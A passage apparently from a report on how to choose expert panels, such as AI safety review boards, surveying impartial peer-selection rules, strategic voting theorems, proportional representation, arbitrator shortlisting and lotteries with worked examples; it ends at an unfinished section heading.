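*Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) gives a rule for panels with many seats that also handles scores. To fill up to 20 seats from 60 people, it forms 20 overlapping groups of six. Each person belongs to two groups, and no two people share both. Each group's winner is the member with the best score from people outside the group. Since one person can win twice, the rule fills between 10 and 20 seats. It guarantees a sixth of the highest possible total score, whereas the two-direction rule guarantees a twentieth when there are 20 seats. In general, for *k* seats and *n* people, the guarantee is about *k*/(2*n*) and requires *k* to be at least 2√*n*.

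Much better guarantees are possible if each person can name only a few others, say at most *d*. In *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024) select people within a fixed budget by recounting the nominations without each person's own ballot. If everybody costs the same and the budget covers *k* people, their deterministic rule selects everyone who ranks in the top *k* − *d* without their own ballot. Leaving out that ballot can move a person up by at most *d* places, so all the winners are in the true top *k*. The true top *k* − *d* always win, so the rule guarantees at least (*k* − *d*)/*k* of the nominations received by the top *k*.

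With 40 seats and up to five nominations each, that is 7/8, and the rule leaves at most five seats empty. An appointing authority that can tolerate a few vacancies would lose little by using the rule. A limit on nominations may also make people think harder about whom to name, though they can no longer support every good candidate they know.

### Quotas

Cembrano and colleagues also studied selection when only some combinations of people are allowed. They assumed that removing anyone from an allowed panel leaves another allowed panel. A cap on members from one country and a limit on the panel's total pay both satisfy this assumption.

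For any such constraint, the coin-toss rule that splits people into voters and candidates still guarantees a quarter. It now selects the allowed group of candidates with the most nominations from the voters. The earlier argument still applies, because the members of the best allowed panel who become candidates also form an allowed panel. The same argument works for scores. No impartial rule can guarantee more than half for every such constraint, because a single-seat limit is one of them.

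With single nominations, randomised rules can do better in two special cases. They can guarantee a third if each candidate has a cost and the panel has a budget, and a half if the constraint is a *matroid*, which means that adding people from any given pool until nobody else fits always produces a panel of the same size. The matroid rule marks everyone who would be on the best allowed panel if their own ballot did not count. It then draws an allowed panel by lottery, giving each marked person a 50% chance of a seat.

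The UN and EU quotas serve here as hypothetical examples, since neither body chose its panel by having candidates nominate one another. The UN's cap of two members per nationality and its limit of 40 seats together form a matroid if each candidate has only one nationality. If each candidate also nominated only one other, an impartial rule could therefore guarantee half of the highest possible nomination total.

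The UN also caps affiliations, and the two caps together need not form a matroid. To keep the example small, suppose each cap is one and there are three candidates:

- X is German and works at the first lab.
- Y is German and works at the second lab.
- Z is Chinese and works at the first lab.

If X gets a seat, neither Y nor Z can join the panel, because Y shares X's nationality and Z shares X's lab. But Y and Z can serve together. The panel's final size therefore depends on who gets the first seat, and only the general guarantee of a quarter applies.

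The model doesn't cover the EU's minimum of one member per country, where suitable people apply, because taking the only Maltese expert off a valid panel would make it invalid. The requirement that at least four fifths of members come from the European Economic Area is also a minimum, and it can be restated as a cap of 12 members from elsewhere only if the rule fills all 60 seats. If the rule left ten seats empty, 12 members from elsewhere would be almost a quarter of the panel. An authority that needs a minimum might therefore have to fill some seats separately.

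### When each person can assess only a few others

If there are hundreds of candidates, a nominator may know nothing about most of them. One solution is for each candidate to review a few others. The US National Science Foundation tried this in a pilot with 131 proposals, in which each applicant reviewed seven others. This approach needs a way to combine the partial reviews and a way to stop reviewers from marking down their competitors.

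A simple method divides people into clusters, has them review only people outside their own cluster, and gives each cluster a fixed number of seats. This works badly if the best candidates are in the same cluster. *Dollar Partition*, a rule by Aziz, Lev and colleagues, in *Strategyproof Peer Selection*, lets the reviews decide how many seats each cluster gets:

1. Divide the *n* people into clusters of nearly equal size.
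2. Have each person score *m* people from other clusters, then rescale the scores so that they add up to one point.
3. Divide each cluster's points by *n* and multiply by *k* to get its quota of seats.
4. Round the quota up and give those seats to the cluster's highest-scoring members.

Each reviewer gives exactly one point to other clusters and none to their own, so they can't change their own cluster's quota or the order of the people within it.

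In an example with 18 people, six seats and three clusters, members of the first cluster give all their points to the second, and members of the other two give all theirs to the first. Fixed quotas would award two seats to the third cluster even though nobody supports it. Dollar Partition gives four seats to the first cluster, two to the second and none to the third. Under this method, however, one outstanding person may earn a weak cluster so many points that a poor candidate also gets a seat.

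Dollar Partition rounds quotas up, so it can select too many people, though the excess is always smaller than the number of clusters. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) corrects this with Exact Dollar Partition, which rounds the quotas up or down by lottery. In its example, four clusters with quotas of about 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 compete for five seats. Each gets one seat, and the lottery gives the fifth to the last cluster about 55% of the time. A cluster's average number of seats equals its quota, which its members cannot affect. The usual methods for rounding parliamentary seats would not be strategyproof here, because a reviewer could change the rounding by moving points between other clusters.

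*Credible Subset*, which Kurokawa and colleagues proposed in 2015, needs no clusters. It takes the *k* people with the highest scores and adds the *p* others (at most *m*) who could get into the top *k* by giving no points to anyone else. With probability (*k* + *p*)/(*k* + *m*), it draws *k* winners at random from this enlarged group. Otherwise it selects nobody.

Everyone in the group then has the same chance of a seat, *k*/(*k* + *m*), whatever *p* is. With 25 seats and ten reviews per person, this is about 71%. But if there are no extra people, the rule selects nobody about 29% of the time, a risk few authorities would accept for a panel they need. An authority could not rerun the rule until it produced a panel, because the rule would then no longer be strategyproof.

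Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PeerNomination*, avoid both the clusters and the risk of an empty panel in most realistic cases. Each person ranks *m* others and has *m* reviewers. The rule named in their title then works as follows:

1. Calculate each reviewer's quota of nominations, *km*/*n*. With 120 people, 30 seats and nine reviews each, it is 2.25.
2. Count the reviewer's top two as nominated, and the third with probability 0.25.
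3. Select everyone with nominations from at least half of their reviewers, which here means five of the nine.

Because the rule judges every candidate separately, a reviewer cannot gain by marking down a rival, but the number of winners varies. If three people rank one another in a ring and there is one seat, each wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others. All three win with probability 8/27, and nobody wins with probability 1/27. In larger groups with accurate reviewers, the number of winners varies much less, and a small addition to the quota can correct its average. The organisers have to fix that addition before they see the reviews, or reviewers could gain by influencing it.

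PeerNomination would work poorly with a field as large as the UN's, where about 2,600 people applied for 40 seats. With nine reviews each, the quota would be only 0.14, and even a candidate whom all nine reviewers ranked first would have about a 0.4% chance of being selected. Raising the quota would fill the seats, but luck would partly decide who got them. Shortlisting people first or collecting many more reviews would be better.

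### How accurate are these rules?

Both research teams tested their rules on simulated candidates with a known true ranking, which reviewers saw with random errors. Aziz and colleagues used 130 people, a target of 25 seats, five clusters and 10 or 15 reviews each. For a fair comparison, every rule selected as many people as Dollar Partition did, which could be more than 25. Over 1,000 runs, Dollar Partition selected at least 20 of the best 26 people, while fixed cluster quotas selected as few as 17. With five or fewer reviews, fixed quotas did slightly better on average, though their results varied more.

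Mattei and colleagues compared two selection rules, PeerNomination and Exact Dollar Partition, with 120 people, 15 to 35 seats, four clusters and 5 to 11 reviews each. PeerNomination found more of the true top candidates in most settings, but not with five reviews. It kept its overall advantage when both rules had to select the same number of people. With nine reviews, it did nearly as well as adding up honest rankings, a method that is not strategyproof.

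These results favour PeerNomination when reviewers can assess at least seven or so candidates, but the simulated reviewers were all honest and fairly accurate. The simulations therefore measure how much accuracy an impartial rule loses, but not how much it preserves when reviewers would otherwise lie.

Lev, Mattei and colleagues (2023), in *PeerNomination*, note that the noise in earlier tests changed the rankings very little. They considered much less reliable reviewers, including some who tend to reverse the true order. If reviewers are close to random, few candidates get nominations from half of them, and most seats stay empty. They therefore gave less weight to reviewers who often disagree with others about the same candidates. In one version, a reviewer's nominations count for half once their rate of disagreement passes a threshold, and for nothing once it passes a higher one.

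Weighting reviewers by reliability creates a new way to cheat. Suppose A reviews B, and both review C. If B expects a bad review from A, B can disagree with A about C to make A look unreliable and reduce A's weight. Lev and colleagues prevent this by splitting people into two halves, each of which reviews only the other. B's reviewers are then all in the opposite half, and B shares candidates only with people in B's own half, so B can't affect the weight of anyone who reviews B.

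In Lev and colleagues' simulations, the weights significantly improved the selection at various noise levels. But the method can detect unreliable reviewers only if most of the others are reliable. They also concede that assuming a single true ranking is often too simple, especially in fields that disagree about methods, as AI safety does. A reviewer who disagrees with everyone may be careless or may be the only one who noticed a serious weakness in a popular candidate's work, and the method treats both the same way.

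Review assignments can also keep people from judging their close colleagues. Aziz and colleagues suggest putting people who might collude in the same cluster, where they cannot affect one another's chances. *Impartial Peer Selection* (Lev, Lyon and Mattei, 2024) describes a method by Xu and colleagues that avoids known conflicts of interest while keeping as much of the reviewers' expertise as possible. The method is impartial only if the network of conflicts is not too large or dense, which may be a problem in AI safety.

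## What if nominators care who else is chosen?

As the chair election showed, experts can still vote strategically under an impartial rule if they care which of the other candidates wins. If no voter is a candidate, any rule is impartial, because no one's ballot can affect their own chance of selection.

Suppose seven experts who are not candidates choose a chair from three people. R would be strict with AI developers, M is moderate, and I is friendly to the industry. Each expert names one person, and ties go to whoever comes first alphabetically.

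| Voters | True ranking | Honest vote | Strategic vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | R, M, I | R | R |
| Two | M, R, I | M | M |
| Two | I, M, R | I | **M** |
| Count | | R 3, M 2, I 2 | M 4, R 3 |
| Chair | | R | M |

The last two voters like R least. By naming M instead of their favourite, they replace R with M. One of them could do it alone, since M and R would then tie at three votes each and M comes first alphabetically.

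The strategic result is not obviously worse. The experts prefer M to R by four to three and M to I by five to two, so M has a good claim to the job. But an appointing authority that reads the ballots as honest opinions would conclude that four of the seven experts think M would make the best chair, when only two do.

Changing the counting method shifts the opportunity for strategic voting to other voters. Suppose each expert ranks all three candidates, with two points for first place and one for second. Honest rankings give M nine points, R eight and I four. R's three supporters can make R win by ranking M last, which leaves R with eight points, I with seven and M with six.

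### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no counting method avoids this problem. Their theorem covers any rule that

- chooses one winner without using chance,
- allows at least three candidates to win, depending on the ballots, and
- has to work whatever order the voters truly rank the candidates in.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship: one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others want.

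The case of two voters and three candidates shows why. One can check that a strategyproof rule under which R, M and I can all win never chooses a candidate whom both voters rank below the same rival. Now let voter 1 rank the candidates R, M, I and voter 2 rank them M, R, I. I cannot win, because both voters prefer R. Suppose R wins. (If M wins, the same argument works with the voters' roles swapped.)

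1. Voter 2 changes their ballot to M, I, R. M cannot win now, or voter 2 would have gained by submitting this ballot in the first place. I cannot win either, because both voters prefer M. So R still wins, although voter 2 now ranks R last.
2. No other ballot from voter 2 can stop R, or a voter 2 who truly ranked R last would gain by submitting it.
3. Voter 1 swaps M and I but keeps R on top. R still wins, or voter 1 would gain by going back to the old ballot.

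So R wins whenever voter 1 ranks R first. The same steps, applied to M and I, show that either voter 1 can always secure M or voter 2 can always secure I. Voter 2 cannot always secure I, because if voter 1 ranked R first and voter 2 ranked I first, R and I would both have to win. Voter 1 can therefore secure M as well, and by the same reasoning I, which makes voter 1 a dictator. Induction extends the result to more voters and candidates.

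Each condition in the theorem matters. With only two candidates, for example, a simple majority vote is strategyproof. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024), Gibbard ended early hopes for randomised rules in 1977 by showing that a strategyproof one must be a lottery between rules where only one voter matters and rules where only two candidates can win. In the example, letting one randomly drawn ballot decide would give nobody a reason to lie, but candidate I would become chair two times in seven, although five of the seven experts rank that candidate last.

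A more useful solution is available if voters disagree only about how strict the chair should be. All seven experts place the candidates in the same order from strict to industry-friendly, and none of them ranks M last. They could line up their favourites in that order (R, R, R, M, M, I, I) and appoint the middle one, M. Supporters of I cannot gain by naming someone else, because that could only move the result towards R, and supporters of R could likewise only move it towards I. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, describes restrictions of this kind on voters' preferences as a very successful way around the classic impossibility theorems.

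This works only if the voters care about nothing but strictness. An expert who favours strict rules but considers M incompetent may rank the candidates R, I, M, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Whoever picks the voters also has a lot of influence over the result, because the method finds the middle of the voters' opinions.

### Voting on each candidate separately

Honest voting is easier in one respect when a panel has many members, because voters can say yes or no to each candidate and everyone with enough support can be chosen. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, proved that such a rule is strategyproof if voters have separable preferences, meaning that whether a voter wants a candidate on the panel never depends on who else is on it.

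In their general version, each candidate has a list of winning coalitions, which are groups of voters who can elect that candidate. A winning coalition still wins if more voters join it. The simplest case is a fixed threshold, such as four yes votes out of seven. Under these rules, a yes vote can only help its own candidate and doesn't affect the others, so voters lose nothing by answering honestly. Barberà and colleagues also proved that, with separable preferences, no other rule both is strategyproof and lets voters elect any possible panel.

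Separability is a strong assumption for an expert panel. A voter may want one lawyer on the panel but not four, or a sceptic only if the panel already has several people worried about catastrophic risk. Such a voter has to guess how the others will vote.

A fixed number of seats can reward dishonest voting even if preferences are separable. Suppose six voters have cast five yes votes for I, three for M and three for R. The seventh voter wants both M and R on the panel but prefers R. If every candidate with at least four votes is elected, an honest yes to both elects both. If the panel has exactly two seats, the same ballot leaves M and R tied at four votes each behind I, and M wins the second seat on an alphabetical tie-break. The seventh voter does better by withholding the vote for M, so that R gets the seat.

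A different voting rule would not help here. Choosing two people out of three means choosing one to leave out, and voters with separable preferences might rank the three possible exclusions in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies, so if all three panels are possible outcomes, only a dictatorship is strategyproof.

Barbera, Masso and Neme (2000), in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*, studied restrictions on which combinations of winners are allowed. They found that strategyproof rules must still use winning coalitions for each candidate, but the restriction determines how the coalitions for different candidates must be connected. An authority that can let a panel's size vary avoids this complication.

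### Proportional representation

An appointing authority may want a panel to reflect the main schools of thought among experts. Giving the seats to the candidates with the most approvals can fail badly at this. Peters gives an example with three seats, in which five voters approve the same three candidates and four voters approve only a fourth candidate. The first three candidates win all the seats, so almost half of the voters approve of no one on the panel.

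Proportional Approval Voting corrects this by giving each voter's additional representatives less weight. A panel with *r* members whom a voter approves scores

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*r*

for that voter, and the panel with the highest total wins. In the example, replacing one of the majority's three members with the minority's candidate costs the majority 5 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 points and gains the minority four.

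Voters can gain under this method by hiding their support for popular candidates. Suppose there are three seats, three voters approve W, X and Y, and two approve W, X and Z. The panel of W, X and Y wins with 8.5 points, against about 8.2 for W, X and Z. If one of Z's supporters claims to approve only Z, the panel of W, X and Z wins by about 7.3 points to 7. That voter gets all three of their favourites because the other voters' approvals are enough to elect W and X.

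Peters proved that every proportional method has this kind of weakness under certain conditions. If *k* is at least three, the number of voters is a multiple of *k* and there are more candidates than seats, no deterministic rule that fills all *k* seats can meet three modest requirements:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two voters' ballots either are identical or have no names in common. If at least one voter in *k* approves a certain candidate and nobody else, that candidate gets a seat.
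- **No gain from omissions.** A voter cannot keep all the approved members they would have had anyway and gain another by leaving names off their ballot.
- **Weak efficiency.** Nobody whom all voters reject gets a seat if enough other candidates have support.

He used a computer to search for a suitable rule for three voters, three seats and four candidates. The search found none, and he turned that result into a proof that people can check by hand. The proof assumes that a suitable rule exists and works out what that rule would have to do as the ballots change.

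| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Panel | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | Y | Z | W, Y, Z | Y and Z must win; call the third winner W |
| W, X | W, Y | Z | W, Y, Z | Otherwise voter 2 would drop W to get both W and Y |
| X | W, Y | Z | X, Y, Z | X and Z must win; if W did too, voter 1 in the row above would drop W to get both W and X |
| … | … | … | … | Ten more steps of the same two kinds |
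| W, X | Y | W, Z | W, X, Y | Voter 3 can drop W, return to the first row and get both W and Z |

The last row contradicts the assumption that nobody gains from omissions. Peters then extended the result to larger numbers. In 2020 he added the weak efficiency requirement after readers found a gap in that part of the argument.

The theorem has some exceptions. Ordinary approval voting meets the requirements with one seat, or with two seats and an odd number of voters. For some small elections in which the number of voters is not a multiple of the number of seats, the computer found rules that work, but Peters knew no short description of them. There are fewer exceptions if slightly smaller groups, those with more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the voters, also deserve a seat. The conflict then arises whenever there are at least *k*² voters, so it would affect a group of 26 experts choosing five people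 as well as a group of 25.

The same conflict arises when voters approve whole parties, which for an expert panel might be schools of thought. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) proves that no rule that treats all voters alike can be both proportional and strategyproof. The paper then considers a weaker requirement, that voters with no approved party on the panel cannot gain by lying. Most common rules fail even this, but Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which gives as many voters as possible at least one representative they approve of, meets it. The voters with the strongest grievance therefore can't gain by lying under this rule, but those who already have a representative may still gain by pretending they don't.

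The conflict may matter less in practice than the theorem implies, because a voter who drops a popular candidate has to be fairly sure that others will elect that person. But on a small panel whose members know one another's views, this is often easy to guess.

### How much impartiality does a jury need?

So far, voters could have any preferences. A jury may be easier to handle if its members mostly want the best candidate to win but have a few known friends and enemies. *Picking the Winners* (Amorós 2009) assumes that all jurors know who deserves to win, but that the authority does not know and cannot check. A juror is fair between two candidates if, whenever one of them deserves to win, the juror prefers that one.

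Amorós proved that no voting method can guarantee the right winner, however the jurors behave, unless every pair of candidates has at least one juror whom the authority knows to be fair between them. If nobody is fair between A and B, each juror might want the same outcome whether A or B is best. The jurors would then vote the same way in both cases, and the result would be wrong in one of them.

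With at least three jurors, this condition is also sufficient if the jurors settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no one can gain by changing only their own vote. In the version for one winner, each juror names a candidate and a number. If everyone agrees, their candidate wins. A lone dissenter can change the winner only if the authority knows that this juror is fair between the two candidates. If there is more disagreement, the numbers determine whose choice counts. A unanimous vote for the best candidate is therefore stable, because the only jurors who could overturn it don't want to, whereas a fair juror would overturn a unanimous vote for anyone else. Few panels would want to choose a chair this way, though, and Amorós concedes that the method is abstract.

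A strategyproof method requires much more. At least one juror must be fair between all the candidates, and the authority must know who that juror is. The authority can then let that juror decide alone, which makes the rest of the jury unnecessary.

*Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies* (Amorós, 2025) offers a more natural method for a jury whose members are also the candidates. Each juror most wants to win and may have one enemy, whose win they always like least. The method requires that, for every two candidates, some third juror regards neither as an enemy. Suppose A's enemy is B, B's enemy is C, C's enemy is A, and D has none. The condition holds. If instead A's enemy is D, B's enemy is C, and C and D have none, it fails, because neither A nor B is neutral between C and D. The number of enmities therefore matters less than who is whose enemy. The condition always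 holds if at least three jurors have no enemies.

The jurors then take turns naming a winner, in an order that depends on who their enemies are:

1. A juror who names themselves passes the decision to the next juror.
2. A juror who names their own enemy makes that enemy the winner.
3. A juror with an enemy who names anyone else triggers a choice between that person and the enemy, which a juror neutral between the two makes.
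4. A juror without enemies who names another person makes that person the winner.
5. If everyone before them has named themselves, the last juror decides freely.

A juror can't block a deserving enemy by naming someone else, because in the third step the neutral juror will choose the enemy if the enemy is best. Amorós proved that the deserving candidate always wins if jurors reason backwards from the end, working out what everyone after them would do. That is a lot to expect of jurors on a large panel. The authority also has to know everyone's enemies, and people seldom list enemies on disclosure forms.

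In AI safety, the most doubtful assumption is that all the jurors agree on who is best. *Aggregating experts' opinions to select the winner of a competition* (Amorós, 2018) instead defines the deserving winner as whoever a majority of jurors honestly considers best. Under this definition, no method can guarantee that this person wins unless the jurors are totally impartial.

### Friends, enemies and rival camps

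Bloch and colleagues found strategyproof rules that need less impartiality than Amorós's, in a somewhat different setting. They divide candidates only into qualified and unqualified, and they allow a rule to use chance or leave the seat empty. They assume that everyone except the authority knows who is qualified. They also assume that any two people are friends, enemies or neutral towards each other, and that everyone wants to win or, failing that, wants a friend to win.

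If the authority knows who is neutral towards whom, it can make each candidate's chance of winning depend only on reports from people neutral towards that candidate. For each candidate *i*, the set *Pᵢ* contains every person *j* whom everyone neutral towards both *i* and *j* reports as qualified. Candidate *i* wins with probability 1/|*Pᵢ*| if *i* is in this set, and zero otherwise. Nobody's report affects their own chance or that of any friend or enemy, so nobody gains by lying. If every two people have someone neutral towards both, the rule always chooses a qualified person when there is one.

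In groups of four or more, no strategyproof rule can achieve this if the authority does not know the relationships. The proof takes two situations with different right answers and changes the ballots from those in the first to those in the second, one person at a time. Strategyproofness implies that the winner comes from a certain set of people when we work forward from the first situation, but from outside that set when we work back from the second, which is a contradiction.

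The authority can still use one of two weaker rules. It can draw one person at random and let them choose somebody else, or draw two candidates at random and let the others vote between them. If each person has an even chance of being qualified, a randomly drawn person with three friends finds a qualified friend 87.5% of the time, but a person with only one friend does so half the time, no better than drawing a name at random. A vote between two random candidates selects a qualified person at most 75% of the time, since both may be unqualified.

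Bloch and colleagues also considered groups where friends of friends are friends and enemies of enemies are friends. Such a group consists of blocs that are neutral towards one another, each of which may be split into two hostile camps. Even if the authority knows all the relationships, a strategyproof rule that always finds a qualified person exists only if everyone is friends or there are at least three blocs. If everyone is friends, nobody minds which friend wins. With three blocs, any two candidates have someone outside both their blocs who is neutral towards them. A field that has divided into two hostile camps has no neutral members, so an authority might need outside experts to judge the candidates.

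### Separating allies

Mechanisms such as Dollar Partition divide people into clusters and have them review only people in other clusters. This can also stop them from helping their allies, provided that allies share a cluster. Olckers and Walsh note that conference organisers can treat ties between co-authors, or between students and supervisors, as a network, which shows whom to put in the same cluster. Copies of one AI model could also be allies.

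Dividing candidates into clusters may prevent the people who know a candidate's work best from judging it. If organisers divided 120 candidates at random into four equal clusters, a candidate's best-informed colleague would be in the same cluster, and therefore excluded, about 24% of the time. Clusters based on co-authorship would exclude that colleague much more often. Ties also form chains, because two people who share a co-author must be in the same cluster even if they have never met. If 100 of the 120 candidates are connected in this way, only the other 20 can judge them.

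Li's study of the NIH suggests this loss could be serious, but the Spanish promotion exams suggest it may be smaller for senior people. Clusters that separate only the closest ties, such as co-authors and colleagues at the same lab, are probably a sensible compromise.

Clusters do not stop people from voting for candidates who share their policy views. An expert who wants a strict panel can support strict candidates they don't know in every other cluster. Putting each school of thought in its own cluster would prevent this, but members would then judge only their opponents and might well favour the least persuasive ones.

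### Choosing future voters

Co-optation gives members another reason to care who else gets in, because the people they admit will vote on later candidates. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 2001) models a society that admits new members over several periods. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody ever leaves. Members want to spend as many periods as possible with friends and as few as possible with enemies.

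Members would vote for their friends if there were only one period, but with several periods they may prefer to make a friend wait. Suppose A is the only member, B is A's friend, and B likes two people, C and D, whom A dislikes. The society lasts two years. Each year, A gains one point for each friend in the society and loses slightly more than one for each enemy. If A admits B at once, A gains a point in the first year, but B then brings in C and D for the second, and A ends up with slightly less than zero. If A waits until the second year, B arrives too late to admit anyone, and A ends up with one point.

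Barberà and colleagues also found that members may vote for their enemies. Since every member in this model can admit a friend without anyone else's vote, the only possible reason for supporting an enemy is the effect on later admissions.

Nominators have a simpler motive to act strategically when the rules require more votes. A trustee who cannot find a majority for a favoured candidate this year may support a weaker one who will vote for the favourite next year. Anthropic's trustees elect new trustees, so they could in principle face this temptation. The model fits them only roughly, because terms last one year and a trustee who regrets an appointment can oppose a second term.

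### Voting against one's own opinion for a good reason

People may vote insincerely even if they all want the same result, as Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 for juries whose members have different information. Suppose three panel members will replace their chair with an outsider only if all three agree. They start with no view about who is better, and each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time.

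The vote of a member with a poor impression of the outsider matters only if the other two members support the outsider. If those two vote honestly, they both have a good impression. Two good impressions and one poor one make it 70% likely that the outsider is better. The member with the poor impression should therefore vote for the outsider, for the good of the panel.

If everyone reasons this way, we can no longer tell from the votes what the members think. A simple majority rule avoids the problem in this example, because a member's vote then matters only if the other two disagree with each other, and their impressions cancel out. Requiring unanimity for important appointments can give even disinterested experts a reason to hide their doubts, though it may look cautious.

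## Does dividing the choice between bodies, or drawing lots, help?

The rules described so far leave the whole choice to one group of voters and change only how their ballots count. An authority can also change who chooses. It could have one body propose names and another pick from them, ask two opposed parties to agree on a neutral person, or draw lots. It can also stop the party under review from choosing and paying its own reviewer, which researchers have tested in a large field experiment.

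### One body lists and another picks

Under the rule of *k* names, a committee votes on a list of *k* candidates for a single seat, and one person outside the committee appoints somebody from the list. Barberà and Coelho (2004), in *On the rule of k names*, found versions of this method in the distant past and in many countries today.

The length of the committee's list largely determines who controls the appointment. Take R, M and I, the strict, moderate and industry-friendly candidates from the earlier example. Suppose everyone on the committee prefers R to M and M to I, while the minister who appoints from the list has the opposite ranking. If the list has one name, the committee gets R. If it has three, the minister gets I. If it has two, the committee does best to list R and M, and the minister appoints M.

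The committee can avoid the fair compromise that the two-name list seems to produce if there is a fourth candidate, U, whom both sides consider the worst. The committee lists R and U, and the minister reluctantly appoints R. This is a strategic nomination, because the committee listed U only to make R look better.

A united committee that knows the minister's ranking can get a candidate appointed by listing them with *k* − 1 others the minister likes less. This works for every candidate except the *k* − 1 the minister likes least, so those are the only ones the minister is sure of avoiding. With 20 candidates and a list of three, that is two people. To be sure of avoiding the half they like least, the minister would need a list of 11.

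Real committees are rarely so united or so well informed. A minister who receives a list of one strong candidate and two hopeless ones will also probably notice, but that helps only if the minister can send the list back.

Barberà and Coelho later studied how the balance of power also depends on *v*, the number of names each committee member votes for. The *k* candidates with the most votes make the list. Suppose seven members draw up a list of three, and four of them agree on everything. If everyone votes for three names, those four can fill the whole list, since their candidates get four votes each and nobody else can get more than three. If everyone votes for one name, the other three members can get a candidate onto the list by voting together, which gives the minister an alternative to the majority's candidates.

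The list may also leave out a good compromise candidate even when committee members vote honestly. *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* examines six listing methods that institutions use. It calls a list stable if no candidate left off it would beat any candidate on it in a majority vote between the two. All six can produce an unstable list even when voters are honest and a stable list exists.

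This can happen with the seven experts from the earlier example. If the list has two places and each expert names their honest favourite, R gets three votes, M and I get two each, and I wins the tie for second place by alphabetical order. The minister then can't appoint M, although M would beat either R or I in a majority vote. A list of R and M would have been stable.

Dividing the choice between two bodies helps most when their interests differ, because then neither can easily appoint a friend whom the other considers unsuitable. It doesn't help if both want a lenient panel, or if the second body has no real choice, as when the UN General Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats. It also doesn't make the listing impartial. If committee members can appear on their own list, one member can still leave another off it.

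### Two opposed parties agree on a neutral person

Parties to a dispute often help choose the arbitrator who will settle it. Some arbitration organisations make the appointment themselves, while others let each side strike names without giving a reason, so that each can block anyone it believes favours the other.

In veto-rank, a common method of this kind, both sides receive the same list of candidates. Each side vetoes a fixed number of names and ranks the rest without seeing the other's answers. The job goes to the candidate with the best combined ranking among those neither side vetoed.

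de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, identified problems with this method. One of them appears when the two sides partly agree. Suppose a developer and a regulator have to choose one of five reviewers, with two vetoes each. The developer ranks them V, W, X, Y, Z and the regulator ranks them W, V, X, Y, Z. Honest parties would both veto Y and Z, but each can also use a veto against the other's favourite.

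| | Regulator vetoes Y and Z | Regulator vetoes V and Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer vetoes Y and Z** | V and W tie | W wins |
| **Developer vetoes W and Y** | V wins | X wins |

If the regulator is honest, the developer gains by vetoing W, and if the developer is honest, the regulator gains by vetoing V. If both try this, they get X, whom both rank below V and W. Each would do better to back down if it knew the other would not, but they have to decide at the same time.

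de Clippel and colleagues propose a method called shortlisting, in which the parties take turns. With five candidates, one side lists three and the other appoints one of those three. This is the rule of *k* names with a committee of one and a list of just over half the candidates. In the example, the developer can get V by listing V, Y and Z. If the regulator makes the list instead, it can get W in the same way. Neither side ends up with X.

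When one side shortlists three of five candidates and the other picks one of them, each side can guarantee that the choice is among its own top three. The side that makes the list can name its top three, and any list of three must include at least one of the picker's top three.

If the side making the list knows the other's ranking, the result is also efficient, meaning that no other candidate would be better for both. Suppose the list leads to X, but both sides prefer W. W can't be on the list, or the second side would have picked W. The first side could therefore have got W by listing W instead of X, because the second side prefers W to X and X to the other names on the list.

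De Clippel and colleagues' experimental results were consistent with their theory about both methods. But shortlisting still gives the side that draws up the list, though not the side that picks from it, a reason to misrepresent its opinion. A developer who lists V, Y and Z, for example, is not recommending Y and Z. Since the side that draws up the list can have an advantage, an authority could toss a coin to decide which side does so.

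Choosing a whole panel this way is harder. Barberà and Coelho have also studied how two opposed parties can jointly fill several posts, such as seats on an arbitration panel or vacancies on a court. They find that how well the available methods work depends on the parties' preferences about whole sets of people, not just individual candidates.

Suppose a developer and a regulator each appoint one member of a two-person panel, and each can choose a partisan or a moderate. Both would rather have two moderates than two partisans, who would deadlock. But each prefers to appoint a partisan whatever the other side does, so the panel ends up with two partisans. The common practice of letting the two appointees choose a third member breaks the deadlock, but it makes the third member's vote decisive whenever the partisans disagree.

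These methods suit disputes where the two sides want opposite findings, as Microsoft and OpenAI did over their panel on artificial general intelligence. An AI safety review also affects people outside the negotiation. If a developer and a government both want a model on the market quickly, they can agree on a lenient reviewer without either using a veto.

### Drawing lots

If an authority randomly draws *k* names from a pool of *n* qualified people, each has a *k*/*n* chance of selection, regardless of anyone's opinion. Once the pool is fixed, nobody can gain by misreporting what they think of the others, whether they want a seat for themselves, for a friend or for their side of a policy debate. The impartial rules that use chance still count some ballots, so they protect only against misreporting to win a seat for oneself.

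But a lottery also ignores what people know about one another. Suppose there are 20 candidates for five seats, whose true quality runs from 1 to 20 points. The best possible panel averages 18 points. A lottery averages 10.5, and about 19% of the time it selects none of the five best candidates. An honest vote would almost certainly do better, and even a fairly dishonest one might.

An authority can reduce the loss by screening candidates first. If it could reliably remove the worse half, the lottery would average 15.5 points and would pick none of the top five only 0.4% of the time. But then people have a reason to influence the screening. One candidate gains little by getting a rival rejected, which raises their own chance only from 5/20 to 5/19. An organised camp can gain more. If the pool contains ten people from each of two camps, and one camp gets five opponents rejected, its expected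 seats rise from 2.5 to 3.3.

A lottery does not remove conflicts of interest either. The draw for Spain's promotion exams put hundreds of professors on committees that judged their own former students, though it did prevent anyone from arranging this in advance.

### Getting into the pool

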